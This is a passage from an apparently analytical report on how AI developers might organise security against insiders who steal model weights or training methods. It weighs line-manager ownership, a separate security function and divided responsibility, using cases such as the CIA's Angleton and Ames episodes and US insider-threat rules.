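The same arithmetic can count against a separate security department. A second control that also causes a two-week delay but lowers the chance of theft only from 2% to 1.9% would save $100,000 and cost $300,000, so the company should reject it. A head of security judged only on thefts would still want it, because the delay falls on somebody else's schedule. The strongest argument for line ownership is that a manager who pays for both the delay and the expected loss would adopt the first control and reject the second.

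Charging managers for the risk of theft is difficult because thefts are too rare for the company to rely on punishing managers afterwards. Over three years, about 94 in 100 managers who skipped the first control would see no theft, compared with 97 in 100 who adopted it. Their records would look nearly identical, and even more alike if the company failed to detect some of the thefts. The company therefore has to charge managers in advance, like an insurer collecting a premium, and somebody has to estimate the 2% annual risk without the control.

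A manager who makes the estimate has an incentive to make it low. Suppose the manager puts the chance at 0.5% and agrees that the control would halve it. The control would then save $250,000 and cost $300,000, so the manager could justify refusing it. It would be hard to show that 0.5% is wrong, so someone other than the manager has to set the figure. Even then, the $100 million covers only the company's own loss. If a thief took a model and used it to attack other people, their losses would not be included in anyone's charge.

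### Pressure, expertise and the view from one team

Critics of line ownership can point to the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, which protesters broke into in 2012. Government inspectors found that cutting costs had often been a priority and had weakened security, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). Broken equipment was part of the problem, and Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility* reports that the plant aimed to repair cameras and sensors within five to ten days, while some other sites did so within 24 hours. Y-12 is an imperfect test, because the intruders were outsiders and a security contractor was involved. But a research head with a model to release would have a similar incentive to neglect security, because fixing a broken alarm might delay the release.

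Supporters of line-management ownership reply that companies can give managers security targets. Mies wanted performance assessments to put more weight on security, and an AI company could tie part of a research head's bonus to how quickly the team removes old permissions. But a bonus that shrank with each leak the team discovered would give managers a reason not to look for leaks.

Even if line management owns security, a second body has to check its performance. At Y-12, the contractors' own assurance systems misled the officials who relied on them. The commission trusted laboratory directors but also demanded rigorous oversight, and Baker and Hamilton wanted auditors outside the line. The laboratories had a government department above them to do this. In an AI company, the chief executive heads the line and worries about the same release date as the managers below, so auditors would have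 to report to the board or come from outside the company.

Mies supported independent audits too, but only as one part of oversight, alongside daily supervision by managers and regular self-assessment. He criticised the weapons agency for letting outside reviews set its security agenda. Annual auditors can find people who have kept access they no longer need, but they can't notice when one of those people starts copying files between audits.

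The objection about expertise is harder for supporters of line ownership to answer. A good machine-learning researcher may not know how a foreign intelligence officer approaches a target, or how to recognise an employee who is being blackmailed. Hamre called scientists the first line of defence, but accepted that nobody could expect them to know all the risks they face from hostile governments, and that they depend on security professionals to turn ambiguous intelligence into workable procedures.

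Training is the usual reply. It can teach a team lead to question a strange access request or report a suspicious conference invitation, but it can't make every team lead an investigator. Mies found that the training itself was poor, with small budgets and an older workforce that thought courses were for new recruits. A company that relies on its managers therefore still needs specialist staff, but to fill this gap they only have to advise, and the manager can still make the decision.

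Line managers can also miss a threat because each sees only part of what an employee is doing. For example, an engineer might ask five team leads for access to one part of each lead's project. Each request is reasonable, so each lead approves it. The five parts together make up the company's best training method, but each lead has seen only one request. Better targets would not help, because all five leads have done their jobs well; training would not help much either.

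Somebody has to combine access records with counterintelligence data. The commission recommended software for this, as well as an integrated security group at each laboratory. Some reviewers wanted to go further. Donald Alston, a retired general who studied nuclear security after the Y-12 break-in, preferred to put the guard force under federal control. POGO's *Experts* reports that he accepted the loss of "local unity of command" in return for better central oversight. He was writing about guards, but a company that wants to catch the engineer with five requests faces much the same trade-off between local command and central oversight.

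Supporters of line ownership can accept a central monitoring team without giving up their principle, as long as the team reports its findings to the research head, who decides what to do. This works well for a finding such as an unprotected backup server. But the research head may struggle to be impartial if they hired the engineer under scrutiny, need that engineer for next month's training run, and told the five team leads to approve the engineer's requests.

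## The case for a separate security function

A research head who decides whether to investigate an engineer they hired has a conflict of interest. Supporters of a separate security function would give that decision to a department that did not hire the engineer and does not need them for the next training run. The long record of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) offers a way to check their argument. The agency gave counterintelligence to a powerful central staff for twenty years, dispersed much of the work for another fourteen, and then rebuilt a central unit.

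### The argument in four steps

Managers have reasons not to find a spy in their own team. Suppose a team lead learns that an engineer has made three trips abroad without mentioning them. If the lead reports this and the trips were innocent, the team may lose a good engineer who takes offence and leaves. If the engineer really is a spy, the project stops while investigators work out what is missing, and the lead has to explain why they promoted a spy. Even an honest lead may therefore accept an innocent explanation without checking it, because there nearly always is one and the lead badly wants it to be true.

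Signs of an insider threat are also scattered across teams, and can be scattered over time. An engineer might ask five team leads for one part each of a training method, so each lead sees only one request. When an engineer changes teams, the new lead may not know about earlier unexplained trips, but a central department can keep one file on a person through several jobs.

Experience of real cases is rare as well. If one team in fifty had a serious case each year, a team lead would wait fifty years on average to see one. A department serving all fifty teams would see one every year, and could hire people who had investigated spies elsewhere.

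Finally, an inquiry has to stay secret from the suspect, which often means keeping it from the suspect's managers. A manager who knows about it may tip off the suspect by withholding sensitive work or behaving awkwardly in meetings. Early on, investigators may not know who the suspect is. When OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book, its investigators could not safely assume that all of those people were innocent.

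All four steps concern people under suspicion. They are good reasons for a separate department to receive and investigate reports about colleagues, but they don't show that it should decide which researchers need to read a project's code. Supporters of full separation reply that investigators depend on logs and access rules, which a manager in a hurry will keep to a minimum. They would therefore give the department the power to refuse, which RAND included in its requirements for resisting leading state services.

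Comparing breach counts across companies is an unreliable way to tell whether it matters if the CISO reports to the chief executive or to the head of IT, because companies don't choose reporting lines at random. A company may promote its CISO because it has just had a serious breach, which would make the senior reporting line look harmful. The senior line could also look helpful only because careful companies tend to have good engineers as well as a senior CISO. The counts would also leave out thefts that nobody noticed, and a CISO with more authority might notice more of them. Following the same companies before and after a change would remove some of these problems, but the breaches that companies have to disclose mostly involve customers' data, so they would provide little evidence about defending against a researcher working for a foreign intelligence service.

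### James Angleton's Counterintelligence Staff

The CIA set up its Counterintelligence Staff in December 1954 under James Angleton, who ran it for two decades. The staff was part of the agency's clandestine service but separate from the divisions that recruited and ran foreign agents. A short history on the CIA's website credits Angleton with winning resources and influence for counterintelligence and building good working relations with the FBI. He had specialists, long experience and enough standing to question the operating divisions, which is much of what supporters of a separate function want.

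He also had good reason to fear that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had a spy inside the CIA. His best friend in British intelligence, Kim Philby, had turned out to be working for Moscow. According to The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors*, which draws on internal CIA studies, the agency then lost a valuable source in Soviet military intelligence in 1959. Two years later it began to receive anonymous letters that led to real Soviet spies high in the British and German services.

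Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, told Angleton that a spy was already working inside the CIA. He also said the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. No later defector could disprove these claims, because a false defector would also contradict Golitsyn.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964. Golitsyn said that Nosenko was a fake, and Angleton believed him. The CIA kept Nosenko in solitary confinement at a secret site in Maryland for four years, on Angleton's orders, according to The Intercept. In 1968 the agency decided, over Angleton's objections, that Nosenko was genuine. John Hart, a CIA officer who later reviewed the case, concluded that his colleagues had tried only to prove that Nosenko was lying, and that nobody had made an honest effort to find out whether he was telling the truth.

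A member of a team that tried to vindicate Angleton's theory later recalled that his colleagues were impatient with critics and often told them that they had not seen all the information. In an organisation that restricts information, people can always give this reply and it is often true, so it can silence a critic who is right. He was a branch chief in the Soviet division, which suggests that at least some people on the operating side had come to share the theory. Angleton's separate position did not guarantee that the operating divisions would argue with him.

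The hunt also reached Canada. In 1970 senior Canadian intelligence officers became convinced, correctly, that there was a spy in their headquarters. One of them suspected James Bennett, the counterintelligence chief of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Angleton at first defended Bennett and scolded a colleague who doubted him. In 1972 Golitsyn read the Canadian files, wrote down three names and settled on Bennett, and Angleton began pressing the Canadians to remove him. By the time a CIA specialist concluded that Bennett had passed a polygraph test, the Canadians had already forced him to retire. They eventually caught a different spy. In 1993 the Canadian government cleared Bennett and paid him 150,000 Canadian dollars.

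Bennett lost his job four years after the CIA had overruled Angleton about Nosenko. The agency had reversed that one decision but left Angleton as counterintelligence chief, and he kept the same adviser.

The CIA's own officers suffered too. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), Angleton distrusted virtually every Soviet agent the CIA recruited and every officer responsible for recruiting one. The long search for a mole did not find one. The agency fired some officers without adequate justification and later compensated several. The harm to operations is harder to measure, but an officer had little reason to recruit a Soviet source if success would make both of them suspects.

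Tennent Bagley, a retired CIA officer who was the first from the agency to have contact with Nosenko, disputed this picture of Angleton. In Hoffman and Ostermann's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014), the proceedings of a conference on Angleton, Bagley complains that critics called Angleton paranoid so often that real Soviet penetrations came to look imaginary. He also argues that secrecy on both sides makes any judgment of Angleton tentative. Bagley was hardly neutral, since he was Angleton's friend and the Nosenko case had dominated much of his career. Secret files could still change the story, as he says, but even the discovery of a real mole would not excuse locking Nosenko up for four years without a fair test of what he said.

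### What happened when the CIA dispersed the work

CIA director William Colby dismissed Angleton in December 1974, after the New York Times revealed that Angleton had overseen a large programme of spying on Americans. Colby already had doubts about the Counterintelligence Staff. He thought its job was basically to get sources inside the Russian services and to question defectors. As for Soviet spies inside the CIA, he said, "we have the whole Office of Security to protect us". That office ran background checks and polygraphs, and was outside the directorate that ran foreign agents. Colby therefore expected another separate office, rather than operational managers, to search for spies.

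The agency cut the staff's budget and numbers, sent much of its work to other offices and made the job of chief a rotating assignment. Ambitious officers began to avoid counterintelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that officers won promotion by recruiting agents, and that few wanted a job questioning other people's recruits. An officer who showed that a prized source was really working for the KGB risked embarrassing a colleague for no personal gain.

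Five current or former CIA employees spied during the following decade. The agency's own history describes this as unsurprising, given the reduced attention to counterintelligence. However, the number is weak evidence because nobody knows how many spies the CIA failed to find in either period. John Walker and Jonathan Pollard, also exposed as spies in 1985, had worked for the Navy, so the CIA's reorganisation can't explain their spying. The Aldrich Ames case is much more informative because investigators examined it almost year by year.

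### What Ames's managers saw

On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered secrets for $50,000. He then headed the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet operations were secure. In June he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten people who were secretly helping the CIA and the FBI. By the time the FBI arrested him in February 1994, he had betrayed over 100 operations, and the Soviet authorities had executed ten sources.

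The Senate committee and the CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, both examined how he had lasted for nine years. The table combines their findings.

| Period | What CIA officials knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City, 1981–83 | Ames drank heavily, had a drunken row with a Cuban official and filed his accounts late | A supervisor recommended counselling; Ames had one session, and his next supervisors did not hear of the problem |
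| Headquarters, 1984–85 | He planned to marry a foreign national | The head of operations accepted advice to move him to a less sensitive job, but nobody moved him |
| Washington, 1985–86 | He stopped filing reports on approved meetings with a Soviet official | The FBI asked the CIA for the reports more than once; they never came |
| Rome, 1986–89 | He was often drunk and spent far more than his colleagues could afford | His supervisor reprimanded him orally, then extended his posting by a year |
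| Headquarters, 1989–90 | A colleague reported his new wealth, which included a $540,000 house bought with cash | One officer began a financial inquiry, which stalled |
| Headquarters, late 1990 | The head of the Soviet division no longer trusted him | Ames moved to the Counterintelligence Center |

Some of this looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Several managers said that alcohol abuse was common among operations officers and that others drank more than Ames. Hitz accepted that drinking alone does not predict spying, because very few of the many people who drink become spies.

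The money was a better clue, but Ames had an explanation for it. He told colleagues that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. Some of her friends had told CIA investigators the same thing before the wedding, and nobody had checked her finances in Colombia. In Rome, a security officer raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but the story seems to have removed any concern. The story was plausible. In 1988 the agency began a year-long investigation of another employee who was spending far more than their salary, and the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

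The CIA could have avoided other failures without hindsight. It did not need to suspect Ames of spying to tell his next supervisor about his drinking, or to carry out a transfer that the head of operations had already approved. Managers who knew him well passed him on without a proper record, so each new manager had to learn about him from scratch.

Attitudes in the Soviet division made this worse. A presidential advisory board examined how the CIA had handled Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had also given secrets to the KGB. It found that nobody in the division could "think the unthinkable" and accept that an operations officer might be a spy. William Casey, then the director, sent the head of operations an angry memorandum in June 1986. It seems to have had little effect on the search for whoever was betraying the Soviet sources, even though Howard's betrayal could plausibly account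 for fewer than half of the more than twenty lost operations.

Hitz found another conflict of interest, which arose because senior managers in the division knew they were suspects themselves. They told him that they had not pressed the search harder because they did not want to seem to interfere. Hitz rejected this excuse and pointed out that they could have given authority to a senior colleague who was not a suspect. The finding is still awkward for supporters of line ownership, because managers who said they were trying to behave properly held back the search, as a dishonest manager would have done.

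Line ownership also depends on managers facing consequences when they neglect security. Hitz recommended that the CIA hold 23 current and former officials accountable. The director, James Woolsey, reprimanded 11, seven of whom had already retired, and fired or demoted none of the 23. The Senate committee called this seriously inadequate. The House intelligence committee also found a series of management failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Sharply Rebukes CIA in Ames Case* (1994).

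### The separate offices that missed Ames

Ames's line managers missed him, and so did the Office of Security, on which Colby had relied. The office polygraphed him in 1986 and 1991, and he passed both times. When the FBI examined the 1986 charts several years later, it thought he had given deceptive answers that the CIA had never resolved.

By 1990 a second specialist body, the Counterintelligence Center, was involved. William Webster, Casey's successor, had created it in 1988 to reunite the scattered work and had moved security officers into it, but it still depended on the Office of Security for polygraphs and background checks. The centre asked the office to re-examine Ames but did not pass on everything it knew about his money. A security investigator then carried out a thorough background check, but her results did not reach the polygraph examiners in time. Both examiners later said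 they might have questioned Ames quite differently if they had seen such information.

Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994) partly blame security officials who failed to follow up Ames's lavish spending in 1990. A later Los Angeles Times article (1994) attributes the investigation's slow start to bureaucratic infighting. A company that leaves the boundary between its security department and investigations team vague could therefore have the same problem, even if no research manager were involved.

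Ames himself was working in the centre during these checks. It had taken him on in October 1990, although its chief knew about the security concerns. The head of his group had heard about them in vague terms, but needed an operations officer and considered the risk "manageable". Ames spent almost a year there with access to information about American double agents.

Secrecy also did some damage. The CIA began its search in 1986 with four people, two of them retired, partly because officials believed a small team was less likely to alert a mole. The team did not draw up a formal list of suspects. By 1988 a single investigator was responsible for both this search and an inquiry covering 90 employees in a different office. Supporters of a separate function are right that inquiries have to be secret, but they should expect managers to use secrecy as a reason for keeping them small.

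The search improved in 1991, when two CIA officers began to work on it full-time and the FBI lent two more. Ames's 1985 meetings with the Soviet diplomat had looked harmless because the CIA and the FBI had approved them, and his bank deposits had looked like family money. In August 1992 the investigators compared the deposits with the dates of the meetings and found that Ames tended to deposit money after he had lunch with the diplomat.

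The Ames case is good evidence that somebody has to combine scattered signs, and it also shows how little staff time that takes. The centre had started looking at Ames's finances in 1989, but it had only one officer with the interest and ability to do the work and kept giving him other tasks. Hitz thought this failure alone delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years.

He also criticised how the specialists defined their skill. They believed good counterintelligence officers needed years of experience with the KGB, and they resisted adding people who lacked it. As a result, the team had few people trained in finance or in gathering evidence for a trial. An AI company's security department could make the same mistake by hiring only former intelligence officers, who may understand foreign intelligence services well but know very little about how someone copies a training method.

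### Where a central staff should report

Angleton's mole hunt and the failure to catch Ames support opposite doctrines. People who remember Angleton worry that nobody can check a strong central staff, because it controls the secrets that would expose its errors, while those who remember Ames worry that operating divisions will not suspect their own members. Hitz thought that counterintelligence at the CIA had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton, but also that officers had begun to use Angleton's name as an excuse for neglecting the work.

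In 1994, CIA officers still disagreed about where the search for spies should sit. The centre's head was also a deputy to the head of operations, so the officials who searched for spies answered to the directorate where a spy could do most harm. Some officers wanted to move the search elsewhere so that people who did not share the directorate's habits could join it. Others predicted disaster because they expected operations officers to stop sharing information with outsiders. They added that the KGB had tried having its spy-catchers report to the top, and that it had worked badly. Webster came to favour separation, and told Hitz that the centre should have reported directly to him and only kept the head of operations informed.

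A serious objection to a separate security function is that it may lack information. At an AI developer, a security department that nobody in research talks to may not know that a new project exists, let alone which of its files matter. But placing security closer to the work does not guarantee access. The CIA's counterintelligence centre was inside the operations directorate and still failed to get what it needed from the Office of Security. The company would do better to give investigators a written right to see project records and make the chief executive enforce it.

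The Senate committee wanted operations officers to serve in counterintelligence before promotion, and counterintelligence staff to have adequate access to current operations. It gave these changes priority over a new reporting line. A company could copy the rotation by requiring future research heads to spend six months with the security department, where they would learn how investigators think and teach them how a training run works. However, people on short postings may go easy on a department they expect to return to.

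Other agencies have tried more separation. The Energy Department created an independent counterintelligence office in 1998. At the CIA, the Counterintelligence Mission Center replaced Webster's centre in 2015. It draws staff from across the agency and trains the workforce on insider threats, and its head is the director's chief adviser and advocate on counterintelligence. This arrangement is closer to what Webster wanted, but an adviser with access to the director may still lack the power to overrule a head of operations.

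### The FBI as an outside investigator

Congress also reduced the CIA's freedom to handle such cases alone. A 1988 agreement already required the CIA to tell the FBI immediately if it reasonably believed that somebody might harm national security, but information still moved slowly between the two agencies. After Ames's arrest, Congress passed a law that required coordination with the FBI on counterintelligence and gave investigators new powers to obtain the financial and travel records of employees with access to secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls this law the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed, though the committee was assessing its own work.

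In *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*, a statement to the House of Representatives, Combest (1995) judged that the changes the CIA and FBI had made were already having a positive effect. It was far too early to know, because Ames had spied undetected for nearly nine years and had been arrested only 15 months before the statement.

An outside investigator has obvious advantages. FBI agents did not owe their promotions to anyone in the CIA's Soviet division, and they knew how to collect evidence that would stand up in court. After the FBI opened an intensive investigation of Ames in 1993, it searched his household rubbish and found a note about a secret meeting. Meanwhile, the CIA let him keep his access to classified information so that he would not become suspicious. This put the information at risk, and a manager responsible for protecting it might have refused to take that risk.

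But an organisation still has to do the early work before the FBI takes over a case. The FBI could have taken over the Ames case completely in 1991, but apparently decided that it did not yet have enough cause to investigate him intensively. That changed only after another two years of financial and file work, much of it by CIA staff. An AI company that notices something odd about a researcher would probably face the same difficulty, since it cannot expect federal agents to look into every unexplained trip.

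An outside body can have the same problem. The FBI had its own long-serving Soviet and Russian spy, Robert Hanssen, during many of the years when it was helping the CIA look for one.

### Checks on the security department

An AI developer that created a strong security function would need some protection against a head like Angleton, and the simplest is a fixed term. Angleton took over the staff in 1954, so a six-year limit would have removed him before Golitsyn defected. His successor might have believed Golitsyn too, but would have had less time to act on that belief and less of a reputation to defend.

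The head of security's term should not be too short. After 1974 the CIA rotated people through counterintelligence, and the work lost both status and expertise. Six years would be enough time to learn the company and finish long inquiries. If the power to dismiss the head early belonged only to the board, the chief executive could not use the term limit to remove someone who was investigating a favourite researcher.

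Outside review would have helped Nosenko more than a fixed term, if it had come early enough. Cleveland Cram, a veteran CIA officer, began his 12-volume history of Angleton's staff in 1978, a decade after Nosenko was freed, and took six years to write it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General likewise produced its nearly 400-page review of the FBI's performance in the Ames case only after Ames was in prison. Such reviews can improve later investigations but come too late to help the person under suspicion.

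An AI company could require a review whenever an inquiry has lasted six months, or whenever the security department wants to restrict someone's access. The reviewer would have to be outside both the department and the suspect's management chain, which probably means a board member working with an outside investigator. The reviewer must be able to read the whole file. Otherwise the department can answer any criticism by saying that the critic has not seen everything, as Angleton's supporters did.

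A standard of evidence matters because even a good warning system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are stealing secrets. Its system flags two of the three and 2% of everybody else, or about 60 people. Only two of the roughly 62 people on the list are thieves. The CIA had a similar problem when its inquiry into 90 employees produced ten suspects, none of whom investigators could then connect to the lost Soviet sources.

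The company could reasonably check the logs of all 62 people, but it could not reasonably dismiss them all. The more a measure would harm an innocent person, the more evidence it should require. A flag might justify a discreet check of company records. Taking away access could require two independent signs that the person had misused it, and dismissal could require proof of a specific act. If the CIA had demanded proof before looking at Ames's finances, it would not have found the evidence that made him the leading suspect.

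Investigators should also write down at the start what evidence would clear the suspect. In Ames's case, records of a large inheritance in Colombia would have been a good explanation for his money. Nosenko's interrogators had no such evidence in mind, since they could treat anything he said in his defence as part of the Soviet plan.

The reviewer should read a sample of closed cases as well as open ones. A department that has to justify only its accusations can avoid criticism by making very few, and might then miss someone like Ames for years.

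## The case for dividing the work

Dividing the work is meant to combine a team lead's knowledge of the project with a central department's wider view and independence. Line managers are responsible for the controls on their projects and watch for odd behaviour day to day, while a central insider-threat hub receives reports, analyses records and runs inquiries.

Differences between the assets also favour dividing the work. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read its full weights, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. A small central team can build and guard that interface. A model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is much harder to lock away because many more people need to know it. A central team deciding who those people are would often be guessing.

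### What the US government requires of a hub

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) include an executive order that required every federal agency with classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) listed what each programme must contain. Each agency head must appoint at least one senior official to set up a process for collecting signs of a possible insider threat and analysing them in one place.

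The standards require other departments to hand over their records, so the hub doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. Security staff provide travel records, reports of foreign contacts and logs of who entered which building. The personnel department provides disciplinary files, payroll records and requests to do outside work. IT staff provide print logs, network audit data and records of unauthorised removable drives. Investigators had to combine records of this kind to identify Ames.

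The National Insider Threat Task Force's later handbook, the *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), describes how a hub handles a warning. An analyst first checks whether the alert is genuine and what else the agency knows about the person. If the concern passes a set threshold, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry or asks trained investigators to do so. Suspected espionage goes to the FBI, under the law that Congress passed after Ames's arrest. Lesser matters go to offices such as personnel or employee assistance, and the hub tracks each case until it is resolved.

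An insider-threat programme is meant to help employees as well as catch spies. According to ODNI's *Full Operating Capability*, a short paper from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, a programme should step in before a crisis and get the employee help, so that they can stay in good standing. A team lead worried about an engineer's debts may be more willing to call a hub that arranges financial advice than one that only opens investigations.

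The guide allows the programme to be independent, answering to the agency head through the senior official, or to belong to the security office or a separate counterintelligence office. Wherever it is, the senior official needs direct access to the agency head and enough rank to negotiate as an equal with the departments that hold the records. Most agencies appoint only one such official.

Some of the more mature programmes also stay separate from the IT department. Network administrators can read and change more than almost anybody else, so they need closer monitoring. The guide advises programmes not to tell IT staff what triggers an alarm, even though they install the monitoring software. An AI developer would have the same problem with the engineers who run the computing clusters where it keeps its weights. Those engineers would have to collect the logs, but the hub should choose the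 triggers and keep them secret.

An agency can meet the minimum standard without any of this machinery, as long as a working group meets and combines the information from each department's paper files. That would probably be too slow for an AI company. Linwei Ding gave Google ten days' notice, and a group that met every two weeks might not have heard about his resignation until after his last day.

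Federal experience is weak evidence that hubs catch more insiders. The task force based its guide on discussions with programme staff and assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. ODNI counts a programme as fully capable once it meets all 26 standards, which shows that the agency has a senior official, a training course and a monitoring system. An agency could have all three and still miss a careful spy, so the standards are more useful for deciding what a programme should include than for judging whether it works.

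### What the government requires of its contractors

Companies with access to classified information must follow a similar rule, which is a closer model for an AI developer because it has to work inside a private business. The Defense Department turned its manual for these contractors into federal law in February 2021, according to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, an article by the law firm Blank Rome. The text, in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, assigns duties to three officials.

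The senior management official is accountable for running the facility and can't delegate that accountability. They must keep up with the facility's classified work and make decisions with a proper understanding of the threat. They appoint a facility security officer, who directs the protective measures, and an insider-threat official, who sets up and runs the insider-threat programme. One employee may hold both posts. If two people hold them, the security officer must be an integral part of the insider-threat programme.

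The rule therefore puts specialists in charge of specialist work but keeps the most senior line manager accountable for the result. Supporters of line ownership would find much of this familiar. The rule's weakness is that the manager appoints both specialists, who may need to challenge that manager's decisions.

Outside checks make up for some of that weakness. Government reviewers inspect each contractor and can arrive unannounced. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that it has done so and corrected the problems, and that management fully supports the security programme. Employees who fear reprisals for reporting a security problem internally can use federal hotlines. According to Blank Rome, the Defense Department's security agency is now signalling that it will hold senior management officials to these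 duties.

Most of this would not automatically protect an AI developer's secrets. The rule covers classified information, so it doesn't apply to unclassified model weights, even if the company also has a classified contract. A company that copied the three posts would have specialists who depend on their boss, but no government inspectors to act as a check on that dependence. It would need a board committee or an outside auditor to do the inspectors' job.

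A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares options for government help that range from binding security standards to voluntary cooperation. The binding option includes inspections, government attempts to break into company systems, and protection for whistleblowers. Under the voluntary option, developers could get wider access to the government's own break-in tests and personnel vetting. Vetting would help companies investigate an applicant's past, which neither a team lead nor a company hub can do well. But Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect voluntary cooperation to improve security only in targeted areas and only at companies that take part.

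The contractor rule also has a good procedure for accepting a risk. A contractor that wants to skip a requirement must explain in writing why following it is impractical, describe what it will do instead and propose how long the exception should last. The exception can't start until the government approves it. An AI company could demand the same from a research head who wants to leave a backup server uncovered until a training run ends. Someone other than the research head, who benefits from the delay, would then have to approve the request.

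### Doing, overseeing and auditing

Many companies already divide responsibility for other risks, such as fraud and breaches of regulation. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a widely known scheme for this, the Three Lines Model. First-line managers produce the company's goods or services and manage the risks of doing so. Second-line specialists advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and answers to the board. The model updated an older scheme, partly to stress that managing risk also means seizing opportunities (IIA, 2020).

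At an AI developer, a team lead who grants access would be in the first line and a hub would mostly be in the second. Under the model, the hub's existence doesn't relieve the team lead of responsibility, and specialists who take part in management's decisions are "never fully independent from management", even if they report to the board. So if the hub helps to decide whether an engineer keeps their access, somebody else has to judge later whether that decision was sound.

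Auditors can lose their independence in the same way. The IIA wants them not to give assurance about any activity they run or recently ran. The National Insider Threat Task Force describes a similar precaution in federal agencies, where a lawyer or inspector who sits on the insider-threat working group takes no part in reviewing the programme. A company that asks its head of audit to help set up the hub should therefore have someone else review the hub for its first few years.

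The model is vaguer about investigations. According to a footnote, some organisations treat them as third-line work, either within internal audit or alongside it. That would suit an inquiry into the chief executive or the head of security, because the hub could hardly investigate its own superiors. But in an inquiry into an ordinary engineer, it would distance the investigators from the logs and the people who understand them.

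Following the model also doesn't guarantee much separation of duties. According to the IIA, the lines describe roles, not departments, and one person may have both first-line and second-line duties. A company could have a research head oversee security on their own project and still claim to have three lines. An AI developer would have to specify itself which duties no one person may combine.

### An engineer's last month

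Suppose an engineer leaves a project on a new training method in April and joins a product team. Nobody removes their access to the old project's code. On 1 June the engineer downloads 400 files from it, although they normally open about ten a week. On 15 June they resign with two weeks' notice.

The table shows one way to divide the seven tasks. The hub is part of a security department whose head reports to the chief executive, and a committee of the board sits above them.

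| Task in this case | Who acts | Who must be told | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules: access ends when people change projects | Head of security | Research heads and all staff | Chief executive |
| Granting access: whether the engineer still needs the old code | Lead of the old project | Hub, with a reason and an end date | Head of security, who can refuse access but not grant it |
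| Running controls: download logs and alarms | Manager of the infrastructure engineers | Hub, automatically | Head of security, if anybody wants to switch off a log |
| Receiving reports: a colleague hears that the engineer has joined a rival | Hub's duty officer | Head of the hub | Nobody may block a report |
| Investigating: what the engineer copied and why | Head of the hub | General counsel | General counsel, if a step may be illegal; otherwise only the board committee |
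| Deciding what happens to the person | Head of personnel | General counsel and the engineer's research head | Chief executive, who must give the board committee written reasons |
| Accepting a risk: leaving other people's old access open until a training run ends | Research head | Head of security, who records it | Chief executive |

On 1 June the alarm goes straight to the hub. It is weak evidence, because engineers often look up old code and most alarms are false. Only the old project's lead can tell the analyst whether the engineer still has a reason to use the files. Naming the engineer might start a rumour, so the analyst asks the lead for a list of everyone who currently needs access, and the engineer isn't on it.

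The hub now has grounds for a preliminary inquiry, and the lead has found a permission that should have ended in April. The engineer resigns on 15 June, and the personnel department tells the hub that day, as the company's rules require. The head of the hub orders a search of the engineer's downloads and uploads over the past two years. Google ran this kind of search on Ding only after a tip.

The search might show that the 400 files are test scripts the engineer wrote and wanted to reuse in the product team. The hub would then close the case, and the engineer would never need to know about it. If the files contain most of the training method and the engineer has sent them to a personal account, the head of personnel has a much harder decision. The hub supplies the evidence but doesn't choose the penalty, because an investigator who has spent two weeks building a case may find it difficult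 to judge it fairly.

The engineer can still pose an insider risk after leaving. Britain's National Protective Security Authority counts people who once had access as insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access. The engineer still knows how the training method works and where the company keeps its backups. Somebody should therefore hold an exit interview, change any shared passwords and remind the engineer what they have promised to keep secret.

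Dividing the work would handle this case better than giving it all to line managers or to a separate department. If line managers were responsible for everything, the old project's lead might never see the download, and the new lead would have no reason to worry about code from another project. A separate department working alone would learn of the alarm and the resignation but would have to guess whether the engineer needed the files. However, the divided arrangement works only if several people pass on what they know in time.

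### Who owns shared work

Critics say that when two departments share ownership of security, neither takes full responsibility for it. There is good evidence for this, including the confusion at Los Alamos over who was responsible for the team that lost the hard drives. The Energy Department later split its insider-threat programme between two offices, and congressional auditors criticised the results in 2023.

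The usual reply is to name one owner for each task, so the second column of the table has one person in each row. If security and research have to decide together, each can wait for the other to act. If the lead of the old project is the named owner of access, that person has to explain why the engineer could still read the code in June. The federal guide allows an agency to appoint several senior officials, for example if it has many sites, but expects them to present a single position.

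Handovers can fail even when each task has a named owner. The CIA's Office of Security was clearly responsible for polygraphs, but the examiners who tested Ames lacked facts that their colleagues had already gathered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer's case needs five handovers: the alarm reaches the hub, the analyst contacts the lead, the lead answers correctly, personnel reports the resignation, and the access team acts on the hub's request. If each works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only about 77% of the time. At 99% each, the figure rises to about 95%. The company should therefore automate the handovers it can, such as the alarm and the resignation notice, and cut any it doesn't need.

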